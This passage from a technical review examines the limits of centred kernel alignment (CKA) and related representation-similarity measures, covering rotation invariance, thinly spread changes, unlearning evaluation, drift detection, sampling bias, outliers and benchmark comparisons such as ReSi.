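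This reply is convincing, but it limits what the study can establish about CKA. The algebra alone proves that CKA misses rotations. The experiments with stored probes are more relevant than the stability scores to whether such changes can matter in practice, though none of these experiments has isolated a pure rotation in a trained network.

### When ignoring the rotation is useful

CKA's invariance to rotation is an advantage when a researcher expects a rotation but can't specify it in advance. *Measuring Learned Equivariance* (Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters, 2026) used this invariance to test how networks handle transformed images. A network layer f is equivariant if transforming the input always changes the features by a fixed rule, f(gx) = ρ(g)f(x). For example, g might be a quarter turn of the image, and ρ(g) the corresponding change in the features.

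Networks can learn equivariance from training images in many orientations, but training doesn't specify ρ(g), the rule for how features change when the image is rotated. Earlier tests had to assume a rule, for instance that the features rotate with the image, which is wrong for some architectures. CKA let Schlesinger and colleagues compare a layer's activations for the original and rotated images without knowing the rule. If ρ(g) is orthogonal, the two sets of activations have the same Gram matrix and CKA is 1, so a score below 1 rules out exact equivariance of this kind. A score of 1 doesn't prove equivariance, because it doesn't establish which rule the features followed.

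The method was tested on simple image filters with all 65,536 possible four-by-four-pixel black-and-white images. CKA was 1.0000 for the Laplacian filter, which is equivariant to quarter turns, and 0.0021 for a Sobel filter, which detects edges in one direction and is not equivariant to quarter turns. A measure based on a fixed rule for the output gave near-chance results for both filters.

The method relies on the features changing by a rotation or reflection. When Schlesinger and colleagues relabelled the Laplacian's outputs without losing any information, CKA fell towards chance level, although the outputs for the original and turned images still determined each other exactly. When the output also included squared features, which no linear rule can describe, CKA was 0.74 for the Laplacian and 0.007 for the Sobel filter. CKA still separated the two filters, but the Laplacian, which is equivariant,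 no longer got a perfect score. For trained networks, they assumed that the rule was approximately orthogonal and found that training on transformed images usually raised the score.

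## Can a change spread thinly over many directions go unnoticed?

Training can add structure to a representation, for example when a model learns distinctions during fine-tuning that it did not make before. The drop in the CKA score depends on both the variance of the new structure and the number of directions it occupies, so the same added variance can cut the score to a third or barely change it.

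### Adding half as much variance again

Suppose a layer has eigenvalues λᵢ, and training adds structure with total variance τ (in the same units), divided equally among m new directions, so that each has variance τ/m. Suppose also that the new structure uses neurons the old representation did not, and that each new direction's pattern across the inputs is perpendicular to those of the old components and the other new directions. The new Gram matrix is then the old one plus a separate part for the new structure.

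The two parts do not overlap, so the numerator of CKA is still Σλᵢ². The squared norm of the new Gram matrix is Σλᵢ² + m(τ/m)², or Σλᵢ² + τ²/m. Dividing by both norms gives

CKA = 1 / √(1 + τ²/(m Σλᵢ²))

The new structure therefore affects the score only through τ²/m. Doubling the number of directions while keeping the total variance the same halves this term.

In the earlier example with 768 components and λᵢ = 1/i, the eigenvalues sum to 7.22 and their squares to 1.64. Adding new variance equal to half the original gives τ = 3.61 and τ² = 13.0. If it is all in one direction, CKA falls to 1/√(1 + 13.0/1.64), or 0.33. If it is spread evenly over 500 directions, τ²/m is only 0.026 and CKA is 0.99. The last column of the table gives the most new variance that still leaves CKA at 0.99 (all values are computed).

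| New directions | Variance of each, relative to the largest old component | CKA | Procrustes cosine | New variance that leaves CKA at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.61 | 0.33 | 0.82 | 2.5% of the original |
| 10 | 0.36 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 8% |
| 50 | 0.072 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 18% |
| 100 | 0.036 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 25% |
| 500 | 0.007 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 57% |

In every row, a third of the changed layer's variance is new. The Procrustes cosine depends only on that share, so it is always √(2/3), or about 0.82. Each of the 500 new directions has more variance than 630 of the 768 original components. A linear probe could use each one to detect a distinction that no linear probe could have found in the old layer.

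Writing the formula with the participation ratio P, the effective number of components, makes it easier to apply to other layers. If the new structure has r times the original variance and is spread over m directions, CKA = 1/√(1 + r²P/m). Raju found an average P of 52 for vision models on CIFAR-10. In a layer with that P, adding structure with half the original variance over 500 directions would leave CKA at 0.987.

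The example needs at least 1,269 inputs, because the 768 old and 500 new patterns must be mutually perpendicular and centring removes one dimension. With 50 inputs, no change can occupy more than 49 directions. The example also assumes that the change is spread equally over the new directions, which is the case where CKA responds least. If a few of them are much stronger than the rest, the sum of the squared variances over all the new directions exceeds τ²/m and the score falls further.

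The assumption about unused neurons also affects the result. Fine-tuning usually leaves the width of a layer unchanged, so new structure has to share neurons with the old. If the 500 new directions point at random within the original 768 neurons, the squared norm gains an extra term, 2τΣλᵢ/768, and CKA is 0.97 instead of 0.99. If they use the neuron-space directions in which the old representation varied least, CKA is 0.99 again (both values are computed).

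### What a score near 1 rules out

A high enough CKA score does guarantee that the largest components have not disappeared completely. If component i of the original is lost, so that nothing in the new representation correlates with its pattern, CKA can be at most √(1 − λᵢ²/Σλᵢ²), whatever else has changed. In the 768-component example, losing the fifth component caps the score at 0.988 and losing the sixth caps it at 0.992. So at a score of 0.99, none of the five largest components can have vanished, but any one of the other 763 could have.

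CKA is a reasonable check that fine-tuning or continued training has not wrecked a model's coarse organisation. It can't show that the model has learned nothing else, because new distinctions may be spread over many low-variance directions. Similarly, when a developer tries to remove particular knowledge from a trained model (unlearning), that knowledge may survive in components that hardly affect the score.

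The training method can limit how thinly a change spreads. LoRA fine-tuning adds a low-rank matrix to a layer's weights. A rank-8 addition to one weight matrix can change that matrix's output in at most eight directions, so a large change in the output would probably show up in CKA. Later non-linear layers can spread the change over more directions, and full fine-tuning does not limit the rank of the weight change.

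CKA also poorly predicts what fine-tuning will do. Sweeney (2026), in *The Geometry of Updates*, proved that two tasks can have identical representations but require perpendicular updates to a model's output weights. For a single example, the update is the product of the activations and the error in the output. If two tasks use the same prompts but different answer words, the activations are identical but the errors differ. In a test where only the answer word changed, measures based on activations alone identified the best training source 20% of the time, no better than chance. Sweeney's method, which also uses the errors, identified it 66.7% of the time. The result concerns the output layer, and Sweeney does not claim that CKA is uninformative in every setting.

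### CKA as evidence that a model has forgotten

In *POUR*, a study of unlearning, Le, Peng and colleagues (2025) wanted to make an image classification network forget one class while keeping the others. They observe that many unlearning methods change only the final classifier, so a linear probe can still recover the forgotten class from the layers below. They therefore evaluate the representation as well as the predictions.

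The ideal result of unlearning is a model retrained from scratch without the forgotten class. Le and colleagues chose CKA to compare models because a new training run may start from different weights and end with a rotated or rescaled representation, and those differences should not count as a failure to forget. This is a good reason to ignore rotation, but it doesn't justify weighting components by their squared variance.

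Their Representation Unlearning Score (RUS) is the harmonic mean of a retention term and a forgetting term. The retention term is the CKA between the unlearned model and a reference model on images of the retained classes. The forgetting term depends on which reference model is used. If it is the original model, the term is 1 minus the CKA on the forgotten class, so a larger change raises it. If it is a model retrained without that class, the term is the CKA itself, so greater similarity raises it.

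POUR-D, the method that changes the network's feature extractor, first uses projection to remove the forgotten class's direction from the original features. It then trains the network to reproduce the projected features on images of the forgotten class. The results on CIFAR-10 include the following.

| Model | Accuracy on forgotten class | CKA with original, forgotten class | CKA with original, retained classes | RUS, original as reference | RUS, retrained as reference |
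|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.42 |
| Retrained | 0% | 0.26 | 0.97 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Gradient ascent | 15.4% | 0.21 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.29 |
| POUR-D | 0.4% | 0.23 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.47 |

When each model is compared with the original, POUR-D's CKA scores are almost the same as retraining's. But the low CKA on the forgotten class doesn't prove that the information is gone. Gradient ascent, which trains the network to get the forgotten class wrong, scores even lower on that class, although its model still recognises 15% of the images. The earlier example of deleting the largest components also showed that CKA can fall about this far while most of a representation's variance remains.

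The version that uses the retrained model as its reference has a more serious problem, because it can rank the original model, which has forgotten nothing, above one that almost never recognises the forgotten class. On CIFAR-10, the original scores 0.42 and POUR-D scores 0.47. On CIFAR-100, however, the original scores 0.68 and POUR-D scores 0.65, although the original recognises 92% of the forgotten class and POUR-D recognises 1%.

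Centring probably contributes to this. CKA subtracts the average activation over the images it compares. When all of them belong to the forgotten class, this removes the class's position relative to the other classes, which a classifier uses to recognise it, and leaves only the differences between images within the class. The score can therefore stay the same whether or not the class is still separate from the others.

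The retention term could also have missed a distributed change. POUR's theory assumes that the features of each class cluster tightly around equally spaced centres. Nine retained classes would then occupy eight equally strong directions, so P is 8. With this idealised geometry, CKA can still be 0.95 when new structure with 1.2 times the original variance is spread over 100 directions (computed). Nothing in the results suggests that this happened, and accuracy on the retained classes fell only from 94.5% to 92.9%. But POUR-D trains only on images of the forgotten class, so its training target does not directly constrain the features of the retained images.

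Le and colleagues prove that CKA between the trained features and their target approaches 1 as the squared difference between them shrinks to zero. But a CKA close to 1 doesn't guarantee a small difference, because rotating the features or adding a component spread thinly over many directions can make the difference large while CKA stays close to 1.

CKA still helped expose superficial forgetting. On PathMNIST, a collection of tissue images, ordinary fine-tuning on the retained classes reduced accuracy on the forgotten class to zero, but RUS with the original as reference was only 0.05, so the features had hardly changed. POUR-D scored 0.63, but on images from an outside source, an attack that uses the features to identify training images succeeded 84.2% of the time before POUR-D and 85.2% after. A linear probe for the forgotten class, trained on the unlearned features, would test erasure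 more directly than any of these scores.

### Do other drift detectors give earlier warning?

If CKA underestimates distributed change, other measures should show more change after fine-tuning. *The Geometric Canary* (Raju, 2026) tested this on 23 pairs of language models with 0.14 to 7 billion parameters. Most pairs are a base model and its instruction-tuned version. For each pair, the paper took the average final-layer activations for four sets of 50 prompts and calculated drift as 1 minus similarity.

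One measure takes the cosine distance between every pair of prompts in each model and calculates the rank correlation between the two lists of distances. Raju calls it Shesha, a name he also uses for feature-split stability. Because this measure compares two models and does not split the coordinates, this report calls it the distance-rank score. Average drift was 25.1% by this score and 12.9% by debiased CKA, though the results varied between pairs of models.

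| Pair | Distance-rank drift | CKA drift | Procrustes drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B and Instruct | 34.9% | 6.7% | 4.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B and Instruct | 33.1% | 6.3% | 13.8% |
| Mistral-7B and Instruct | 18.5% | 6.5% | 14.1% |
| BLOOM-560M and BLOOMZ | 35.5% | 31.6% | 23.1% |
| Pythia-1B and Pythia-1B-deduped | 10.6% | 3.5% | 2.6% |

Rotating a representation leaves cosine distances unchanged, so the distance-rank score is as insensitive to rotation as CKA is. Raju therefore can't be right to attribute the difference to CKA's invariance to rotation. CKA weights components by their squared variance, whereas a rank correlation depends on the order of the distances, which many small changes can disturb.

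Distance-rank drift and CKA drift have different scales, so a ratio of two to one between them does not mean that CKA missed half of the change. When Raju added plain Gaussian noise to 16 language models, the distance-rank drift was 1.5 to 1.7 times the CKA drift at every noise level. The average ratio after instruction tuning was only a little higher, at 1.96. The ratios for the two Llama pairs, both above five, are much harder to explain by scale.

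The Llama pattern would arise if a few dominant components survived tuning while many weaker ones changed. But Procrustes drift should then be higher than CKA drift, and for the 1B pair it is lower. Across all 23 pairs, Procrustes drift is below CKA drift in the 11 models with up to 1.1 billion parameters and above it in the 12 larger ones. This split could come from model size or from a difference in how the scores were computed, and Raju does not explain it. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that instruction tuning spread changes thinly over many directions.

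The "deduped" Pythia model was trained separately on a version of the data without duplicates, rather than fine-tuned from the other Pythia model. The two are still closer by CKA than any of the other 22 pairs.

Raju also added increasing noise to 26 sentence-embedding models, which turn sentences into vectors, and measured how accurately they classified sentiment. The rank correlation between drift and loss of accuracy was 0.937 for CKA, 0.935 for Procrustes and 0.927 for the distance-rank score, so all three put the damaged models in nearly the same order. This is an easy test, because any measure that rises steadily with the noise will do well.

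The claim of earlier warning depends on a fixed threshold of 5% drift. The distance-rank score crossed it before CKA in 19 of the 26 models, and they crossed it together in the other seven. The average noise level at crossing was 0.123 for the distance-rank score and 0.136 for CKA, about one experimental step apart. Since the distance-rank score is higher for the same noise, it will tend to cross any shared threshold first. Lowering the threshold for CKA to about 4% would remove most of its disadvantage.

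The shared scale is a bigger problem for Procrustes, which Raju criticises for false alarms. Among models altered with LoRA whose accuracy fell by less than one percentage point, Procrustes flagged 44% and the other two measures 7.3% (a figure in the same paper gives 38.7% and 6.5%). But Procrustes drift grows in proportion to the noise and CKA drift in proportion to its square, so a small change always looks larger by Procrustes. Doubling the noise from 0.05 to 0.10 roughly doubled Procrustes drift, from 0.076 to 0.154, while CKA drift rose more than fourfold, from 0.009 to 0.039. At the smallest LoRA change, drift was 1.50% by Procrustes and 0.04% by the distance-rank score, but squaring the Procrustes value gives 0.02%, which is the smaller of the two.

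The three measures detected damage in the LoRA models almost equally well by AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. The AUC was 0.990 for the distance-rank score, 0.988 for Procrustes and 0.987 for CKA. A "false alarm" here is a flagged change that leaves sentiment classification intact, though it may still affect other abilities.

### The noise floor

CKA estimates also depend on how many inputs and neurons a researcher samples. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* derives how far plain CKA is biased upward when there are few inputs. If two unrelated networks have d₁ and d₂ independent features with unit variance, the true covariance between any feature of one and any feature of the other is zero, but its estimate from n inputs has an expected square of 1/(n − 1). Over all d₁d₂ pairs, these expected squares add up to d₁d₂/(n − 1). The score that unrelated networks get by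 chance therefore grows with the ratio of features to inputs.

The chance level for two unrelated representations with the same spectrum is about P/(n + P), where P is the participation ratio. The values below are computed for two kinds of 768-feature layer.

| Inputs | Chance-level CKA, all components equally strong | Chance-level CKA, eigenvalues falling as 1/i |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.94 | 0.39 |
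| 1,000 | 0.43 | 0.03 |
| 10,000 | 0.07 | 0.003 |

With 50 inputs and a flat spectrum, two unrelated networks would have a CKA of 0.94, so a score that high would not be evidence that fine-tuning had preserved a representation.

Debiased CKA corrects for this by leaving out the terms that pair an input with itself. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* cites work on such corrections by Murphy and colleagues (2024) and by Chun, Canatar and colleagues (*Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, 2025).

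The bias may also affect the unlearning results, because Le and colleagues give the plain formula for CKA. On the forgotten class, the CKA between the original and retrained models is 0.60 for CIFAR-100 and 0.26 for CIFAR-10, which they interpret as a sign that the classes of CIFAR-100 are more entangled. But CIFAR-100 has a tenth as many images per class. For a participation ratio of 50, going from 1,000 images to 100 would raise the chance level from 0.05 to 0.33 (computed), so part of the difference could be sampling bias.

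Sampling only some of the neurons has the opposite effect. Neuroscientists usually record from a small fraction of the cells in a brain area, and researchers sometimes sample neurons from large networks to save memory. Chun and colleagues showed that the usual debiased estimator then gives a score that is too low. The denominator compares each representation with itself, so each sampled neuron is also multiplied by itself. This inflates the denominator but not the numerator, which compares two separate samples of neurons.

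For samples of Q₁ and Q₂ neurons from representations with participation ratios P₁ and P₂, the expected score is approximately

true CKA / √((1 + (P₁ − 1)/Q₁)(1 + (P₂ − 1)/Q₂))

For two identical representations with a participation ratio of 32, sampling 100 neurons separately from each would give a score of about 0.76. In one of the synthetic settings that Chun and colleagues tested, with 300 equally strong dimensions and 200 sampled neurons, the formula gives 0.40, although the true value is 1 (both scores are computed). Using more inputs doesn't reduce this bias. Their estimator also leaves out the terms that pair a neuron with itself, which removes most of it.

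### Calibration and the convergence of models

Correcting for chance can overturn a conclusion. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis (Huh et al., 2024) holds that neural networks' representations become more alike as the networks grow, even between vision and language models. Larger models usually have wider layers, which raise the chance level of CKA when the number of inputs stays the same. They also have more layers, and researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the highest score. The highest of 2,304 scores (48 layers by 48) will tend to exceed the highest of 144 (12 by 12) even if no layers are related.

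*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* corrects for both effects by shuffling. Reordering the rows of one representation breaks the pairing of inputs between the two models but leaves each representation's geometry intact. Repeating this many times shows which scores arise by chance. The calibrated score is zero unless the real score exceeds a high percentile of the shuffled scores. Scores above that threshold are rescaled so that a perfect match is still 1. When the reported number is the highest over all pairs of layers, the whole search is repeated for each shuffle.

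After calibration, most of the apparent convergence in global measures such as CKA disappeared. The overlap in nearest neighbours across vision and language models remained significant, but the similarity in distances between those neighbours did not. Nearest-neighbour measures have a much lower chance level, k/(n − 1) for k neighbours among n inputs, which doesn't depend on layer width. The earlier CKA evidence therefore reflected the size of the models more than a shared global geometry.

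### Telling a small drop from sampling error

Shuffling tests whether two representations are related at all. A model and its fine-tuned version would pass this test even after substantial changes, so the relevant comparison is with a perfect match. Sampling causes less trouble in this comparison because, if fine-tuning changes nothing, CKA over the same neurons is exactly 1 on any set of inputs. A drop to 0.992 therefore reflects a real change on those inputs, as long as the drop exceeds rounding error and any randomness in the network itself, such as active dropout.

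Sampling error matters when a researcher generalises to other inputs or claims that one model drifted more than another. The researcher can check it by computing debiased CKA on several non-overlapping sets of inputs and seeing how much the drop varies. If two models' drops differ by less than this variation, the researcher can't tell from these data which model changed more. The standard bootstrap is unsuitable because it draws inputs with replacement, and an input drawn twice brings back the self-pairs that debiasing removes.

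Even a drop that is clearly real is hard to interpret without a reference for its size, such as the distance between training runs, as in the BERT tests of Ding and colleagues, or the drop after a similar amount of fine-tuning on harmless data. More inputs make the estimate more precise but don't make the drop larger. In the 500-direction example, the score settles at 0.992 with more inputs. The new structure in that example has 50% of the original variance, but structure in a single new direction would give the same score with only 2.2% (computed).

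## How do the measures compare when tested on different kinds of change?

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) tracks some kinds of change better than other measures do and some worse. Ding and colleagues built four benchmarks in 2021, including the component-deletion test on BERT, where CKA did badly. Each benchmark varies a different aspect of the networks, but all four score a measure by the rank correlation between the distances it gives and the differences in accuracy.

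### Moving to a different layer

CKA did best when the main difference between representations was depth. This test used all 12 layers of ten BERT models trained from different seeds, for a total of 120 representations. Linear probes were trained on each representation for both SST-2, the film-review task, and QNLI, the task of deciding whether a sentence contains the answer to a question.

| Probe task | CKA | Procrustes | PWCCA |
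|---|---|---|---|
| QNLI | 0.876 | 0.862 | 0.763 |
| SST-2 | 0.905 | 0.890 | 0.829 |

What a probe can read from BERT depends strongly on depth and only weakly on the random seed. A good measure for this benchmark should therefore be much more sensitive to depth than to the seed. This favours CKA, which emphasises the large components, over PWCCA, which gives more weight to the components that vary with the seed.

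CKA's lead over Procrustes is small and did not clearly hold for images. On two image-classification tasks, with 70 representations from five ResNet-14 models, the correlations with probe accuracy were 0.507 and 0.372 for CKA and 0.485 and 0.363 for Procrustes. Procrustes was slightly ahead on both tasks by a second rank statistic, Kendall's τ. PWCCA could not be used because the layers had more neurons than there were inputs.

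### Changing only the seed

The order reverses when networks differ only in their fine-tuning seed. This benchmark used 100 BERT models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights on MNLI, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The models do about equally well on sentences like those in their training data, but their accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60% on one part of HANS. HANS is a test set of misleading pairs, such as "The judge thanked the nurse" and "The nurse thanked the judge", where the words match but the second sentence doesn't follow from the first.

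The models in two further sets differed in more than their fine-tuning seed. One set had 100 smaller BERT models, from ten pretraining seeds with ten fine-tuning seeds each, tested on sentences with antonyms or numbers. The other had 100 ResNet-14 models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on CIFAR-10C, which applies 19 kinds of corruption, such as noise, to the images. The correlations below are averages over layers and, for CIFAR-10C, over corruptions.

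| What varied | Accuracy on | CKA | Procrustes | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning seed | HANS | 0.462 | 0.551 | 0.568 |
| Both seeds | antonym sentences | 0.227 | 0.243 | 0.204 |
| Both seeds | number sentences | 0.122 | 0.071 | 0.031 |
| Training seed | CIFAR-10C | 0.041 | 0.060 | not computed |

On HANS, the differences between the three measures were statistically significant at most layers. The distances were computed from ordinary MNLI sentences, so a measure could partly predict how models would differ on unfamiliar sentences without using any of those sentences. PWCCA's sensitivity to the seed was a weakness in the depth benchmark, but it was useful here because some differences between seeds changed the models' behaviour.

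Ding and colleagues suggest that CKA does worse on HANS because it misses moderate differences in the smaller singular values. The deletion results fit this explanation, but the HANS benchmark didn't test it directly, since nobody removed components from these models to see which ones carried the signal. Even the best correlation, 0.568, is too low to predict how an individual model will behave.

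No measure predicted accuracy well on the last three tests. For the number sentences, the correlations were not significant at most layers. The accuracies varied less than on HANS, so there was less variation to predict, and changing two seeds at once may also have added differences unrelated to the test.

Averaged over the six language results, including deletion, Procrustes scored 0.580, CKA 0.557 and PWCCA 0.544. The common advice to prefer Procrustes is based on this average, but most of its advantage over CKA comes from the deletion benchmark, the one test designed around small components. Without that benchmark, Procrustes averages 0.523 and CKA 0.518 (computed).

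### Changes that leave behaviour intact

CKA can also respond to changes it should ignore. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2023), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, analysed how simple transformations affect the score. They explained its sensitivity to outliers and to changes that keep the data linearly separable, and found ways to alter CKA without substantially changing what a model does.

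The four photographs from the earlier example show how a harmless change can do this. In the first network, the lighting neuron is 1 for daylight and −1 for night. Multiplying its value by four is the same, after centring, as moving both daylight photographs six units further from the night ones. This preserves every linear distinction, and the next layer can undo it by dividing its weights on that neuron by four.

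The patterns stay the same, but the eigenvalues change from 16 and 4 to 16 and 64, so

CKA = (16 × 16 + 4 × 64) / (√(16² + 4²) × √(16² + 64²)) ≈ 0.47

The table compares this case with the earlier one, in which the second network encoded the picture's format instead of the lighting. All values are computed.

| Change | Lighting still linearly readable? | CKA | Procrustes cosine | PWCCA | CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
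| Lighting replaced by format | no | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Lighting made four times as strong | yes | 0.47 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

CKA ranks the two changes in the wrong order, and Procrustes gives them the same score. Only the CCA measures rank them correctly, because they ignore how strong a feature is. But this also makes them count noise as much as signal, as the earlier example with faint traces showed.

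CKA misses the loss and raises the false alarm for the same reason: it weights directions by their variance. Losing the lighting information barely lowers the score when lighting accounts for little of the variance. Once lighting accounts for much of the variance in one network, it dominates that network's Gram matrix, and the animal–vehicle distinction that both networks share has little effect on the score.

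### One outlier among a thousand inputs

A single input can have the same effect. For example, a representation of 1,000 inputs might have 52 equally strong components, with every input equally far from the average. If only one input moves, in a direction in which the others do not vary, its distances to all the others grow in a regular way.

| Distance moved, in multiples of an input's usual distance from the average | Variance added | CKA with the original | Procrustes cosine |
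|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| 20 | 40% | 0.33 | 0.85 |
| 50 | 250% | 0.06 | 0.55 |

In this calculation, adding only a tenth to the variance lowers CKA to 0.81, because all the added variance lies in one direction. This is the reverse of the result for changes spread thinly across many directions.

Moving a whole group of inputs works in a similar way. As the group moves further off, the new Gram matrix comes to record little except which inputs moved. CKA with the original then depends on how well the original already separated those inputs from the rest. If the group is a fraction ρ of the inputs, the score approaches

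ρ/(1 − ρ) × ‖m‖²/s × √P

where m is the group's average position before the move, s is the average squared length of all the centred activation vectors, and P is the participation ratio. For the two daylight photographs the limit is 0.24. For a random group, whose average lies near the origin, it is close to zero.

An outlier can also make unrelated representations look alike. Two unrelated representations of the kind described above have a CKA of about 0.05 by chance. If the same input lies 20 times the usual distance away in both, CKA rises to 0.90 (computed), although the representations of the other 999 inputs remain unrelated. Users should therefore recompute an unexpectedly high or low score without the most distant inputs.

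Debiased CKA avoids this problem when only one input moves in an unused direction. The move changes only that input's inner product with itself, which the debiased estimator leaves out, so the score stays at exactly 1. This no longer holds if two or more inputs move together, because their inner products with each other grow too.

### Duplicated features

Two networks can compute the same function and still have a CKA close to zero. *Contravariance Theory* proves this with two features whose centred patterns are perpendicular and equally strong. Network A has M copies of the neuron for the first feature and one neuron for the second, and Network B has the reverse. Each network divides the outgoing weights among the copies, so the next layer receives the same input in both.

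Copies of a feature add up in the Gram matrix, so in network A the first feature has weight M and the second has weight 1. In network B the weights are swapped. CKA is therefore 2M/(M² + 1).

| Copies of the duplicated neuron | CKA | Procrustes cosine | CCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 1.00 |

The Procrustes cosine, computed here as 2√M/(M + 1), also tends to zero, but more slowly. CCA stays at 1 because an invertible linear map turns either representation into the other.

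A trained network is unlikely to contain hundreds of exact copies, but rescaling its neurons can shift the balance between features in the same way. In a ReLU layer, multiplying a neuron's activation by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the network's function unchanged. *Contravariance Theory* points out that brain recordings can also shift this balance. Electrodes sample neurons from a few places, and neighbouring neurons often respond to similar things, so some features appear in the data many more times than others. Recording more neurons from the same places doesn't correct this.

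The theorem shows how low CKA can fall when nothing that matters to the next layer has changed. Finding the typical drop would require measuring how unevenly real networks repeat their features.

### ReSi: 24 measures on six tests

The examples above change one thing at a time. Training changes many, and Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024), in *ReSi*, tested 24 similarity measures on differences that arise in trained networks. The benchmark covers 14 architectures and seven data sets of text, images and graphs (networks of linked items, such as papers that cite each other). It has six tests:

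- **Accuracy difference:** do models that are further apart differ more in accuracy?
- **Output difference:** do they differ more in the probabilities they give to each answer?
- **Label randomisation:** can the measure separate models trained on correct labels from models trained on partly or wholly random ones?
- **Shortcuts:** can it separate models by how reliably a planted clue, such as a coloured dot in the image, gave away the answer during training?
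- **Augmentation:** can it separate models by how much the training data had been distorted?
- **Layer order:** do layers become less similar the further apart they are in one network?

The accuracy, output and layer tests use rank correlations. The other three tests use groups of trained models, usually five per group, and check whether similarity is higher for pairs from the same group than for pairs from different groups. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for perfect separation. Random guessing would give about 0.29 with three groups and 0.44 with two (computed).

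The table gives results for BERT on SST-2 and for ResNet-18, an image model, on a 100-class version of ImageNet. Ranks are out of 24 measures and are computed from the published scores. Tied measures share the better rank.

| Test | CKA, BERT | Procrustes, BERT | CKA, ResNet-18 | Procrustes, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy difference | −0.06 (10th) | −0.14 (16th) | 0.36 (1st) | 0.21 (5th) |
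| Output difference | 0.48 (7th) | 0.40 (10th) | 0.30 (3rd) | 0.24 (6th) |
| Label randomisation | 0.59 (7th) | 0.49 (9th) | 1.00 (1st) | 0.72 (17th) |
| Shortcuts | 0.38 (13th) | 0.43 (9th) | 1.00 (1st) | 1.00 (1st) |
| Augmentation | 0.61 (2nd) | 0.52 (5th) | 0.90 (5th) | 0.71 (10th) |
| Layer order | 0.96 (8th) | 0.99 (2nd) | 0.87 (5th) | 0.55 (6th) |

Over all tests, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and 11th for graphs. It won none of the six BERT tests above, so it came first for language by seldom doing very badly. Procrustes ranked in the top half in every domain. Jaccard similarity, which measures how much each input's ten nearest neighbours in one representation overlap with its ten nearest in the other, was the best measure overall for images. Neighbour-based measures also did well on graphs.

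No measure did best in every test, and the results vary a good deal even within one domain. CKA's correlation with accuracy differences was 0.36 for ResNet-18, the highest of any measure, but between −0.26 and 0.16 for the other six image models on the same data. For SmolLM2, the largest language model tested, with 1.7 billion parameters, CKA correlated with output differences better than Procrustes did on SST-2 (0.52 versus 0.36) but worse on MNLI (0.08 versus 0.39).

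Low-variance directions and rotation don't explain all of CKA's weaker results. In the BERT test with random labels, CKA scored 0.59, while concentricity, a much cruder statistic, scored 0.96. Concentricity is the average cosine between each input's activations and the mean activation. CKA loses this information because it subtracts the mean before comparing representations. Overall size also matters. A version of Procrustes that doesn't rescale the representations to equal size scored 0.86 on this test, compared with 0.49 for the usual version, although it did worse than the usual version on the augmentation test for both BERT and ResNet-18.

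The benchmark gives some support for ignoring rotation when comparing separately trained networks. Permutation Procrustes can reorder neurons but not rotate the representation, so its result depends on the axes. It scored lower than ordinary Procrustes on all six ResNet-18 tests and on four of the six BERT tests. Some of that gap may come from differences in preprocessing.

CKA's first place in language shows that the differences these training procedures produce often affect the large components, where CKA can detect them. It doesn't refute the deletion results or the failures of stored probes, because none of the six tests isolates either of CKA's limits by deleting small components or by rotating a representation while keeping an old readout.

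### Who decides which representations are similar?

Each of these benchmarks needs a standard for judging the measures, and the choice of standard affects which measure scores best. Accuracy is the simplest standard, but it can't distinguish models that make different mistakes equally often. This problem is worst in ReSi's accuracy test, where the models differ only in their seed and probably have similar accuracies. That may be why so many of the correlations are close to zero.

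Comparing individual outputs avoids this, but there is more than one way to compare them. For BERT models fine-tuned on MNLI, CKA had a correlation of 0.30 with differences in the predicted probabilities and −0.01 with the share of inputs on which the models chose different answers. For second-order cosine similarity, a neighbour-based measure, the correlations were 0.16 and 0.55. Both comparisons used the same models and representations. Outputs also depend on the final classifier, so a difference between them may not come from the representation.

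The third approach is to train models differently on purpose, as in the tests with random labels and shortcuts. This assumes that models trained differently also represent their inputs differently. Klabunde and colleagues checked the models' accuracy and dropped groups that behaved too much alike. This makes the assumption more plausible, but it also removes the subtler cases, and models that behave alike may still represent their inputs differently.

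These tests can disagree. PWCCA ordered BERT's layers perfectly, with a correlation of 1.00, but its correlation with output differences between models on the same task was −0.32. That makes it the best measure for BERT by the first test and nearly the worst by the second.

The results also depend on which models are compared. *Contravariance Theory* discusses a 2024 comparison by Bo and colleagues in which CKA and a related measure tracked behaviour better than ridge regression did. That comparison included many poorly performing networks with random filters. The theory predicts the opposite result for networks that all perform well on a hard task, because their remaining differences in CKA would mostly reflect irrelevant scaling and duplication, but this has not been tested.

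A benchmark can therefore help researchers choose a measure for a particular purpose, such as detecting shortcuts in image models, but it can't establish a general ranking. Tests that apply a known change to a representation avoid part of this problem, because the experimenter knows whether anything was lost. However, training may rarely produce such clean changes.

The final table combines the two kinds of evidence and also includes rotation, which leaves all three measures at a perfect match. Feature-split stability, the statistic from Raju, can change under rotation, but like CKA it is unaffected by uniform rescaling.

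| Change | Does it affect what the network can do? | CKA | Procrustes | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different layer of BERT | yes | tracks it best | tracks it almost as well | tracks it less well |
| Small components deleted from BERT | yes | weakest response | strong response | strongest response |
| Fine-tuning seed, judged on HANS | yes, on unfamiliar sentences | moderate | somewhat better | slightly better again |
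| Seeds, judged on antonyms, numbers or corrupted images | yes | weak | weak | weak where computed |
| Random training labels, ResNet-18 | yes | separates the groups fully | partly | partly |
| One input moved far away | only for that input | large false alarm | smaller false alarm | no response |
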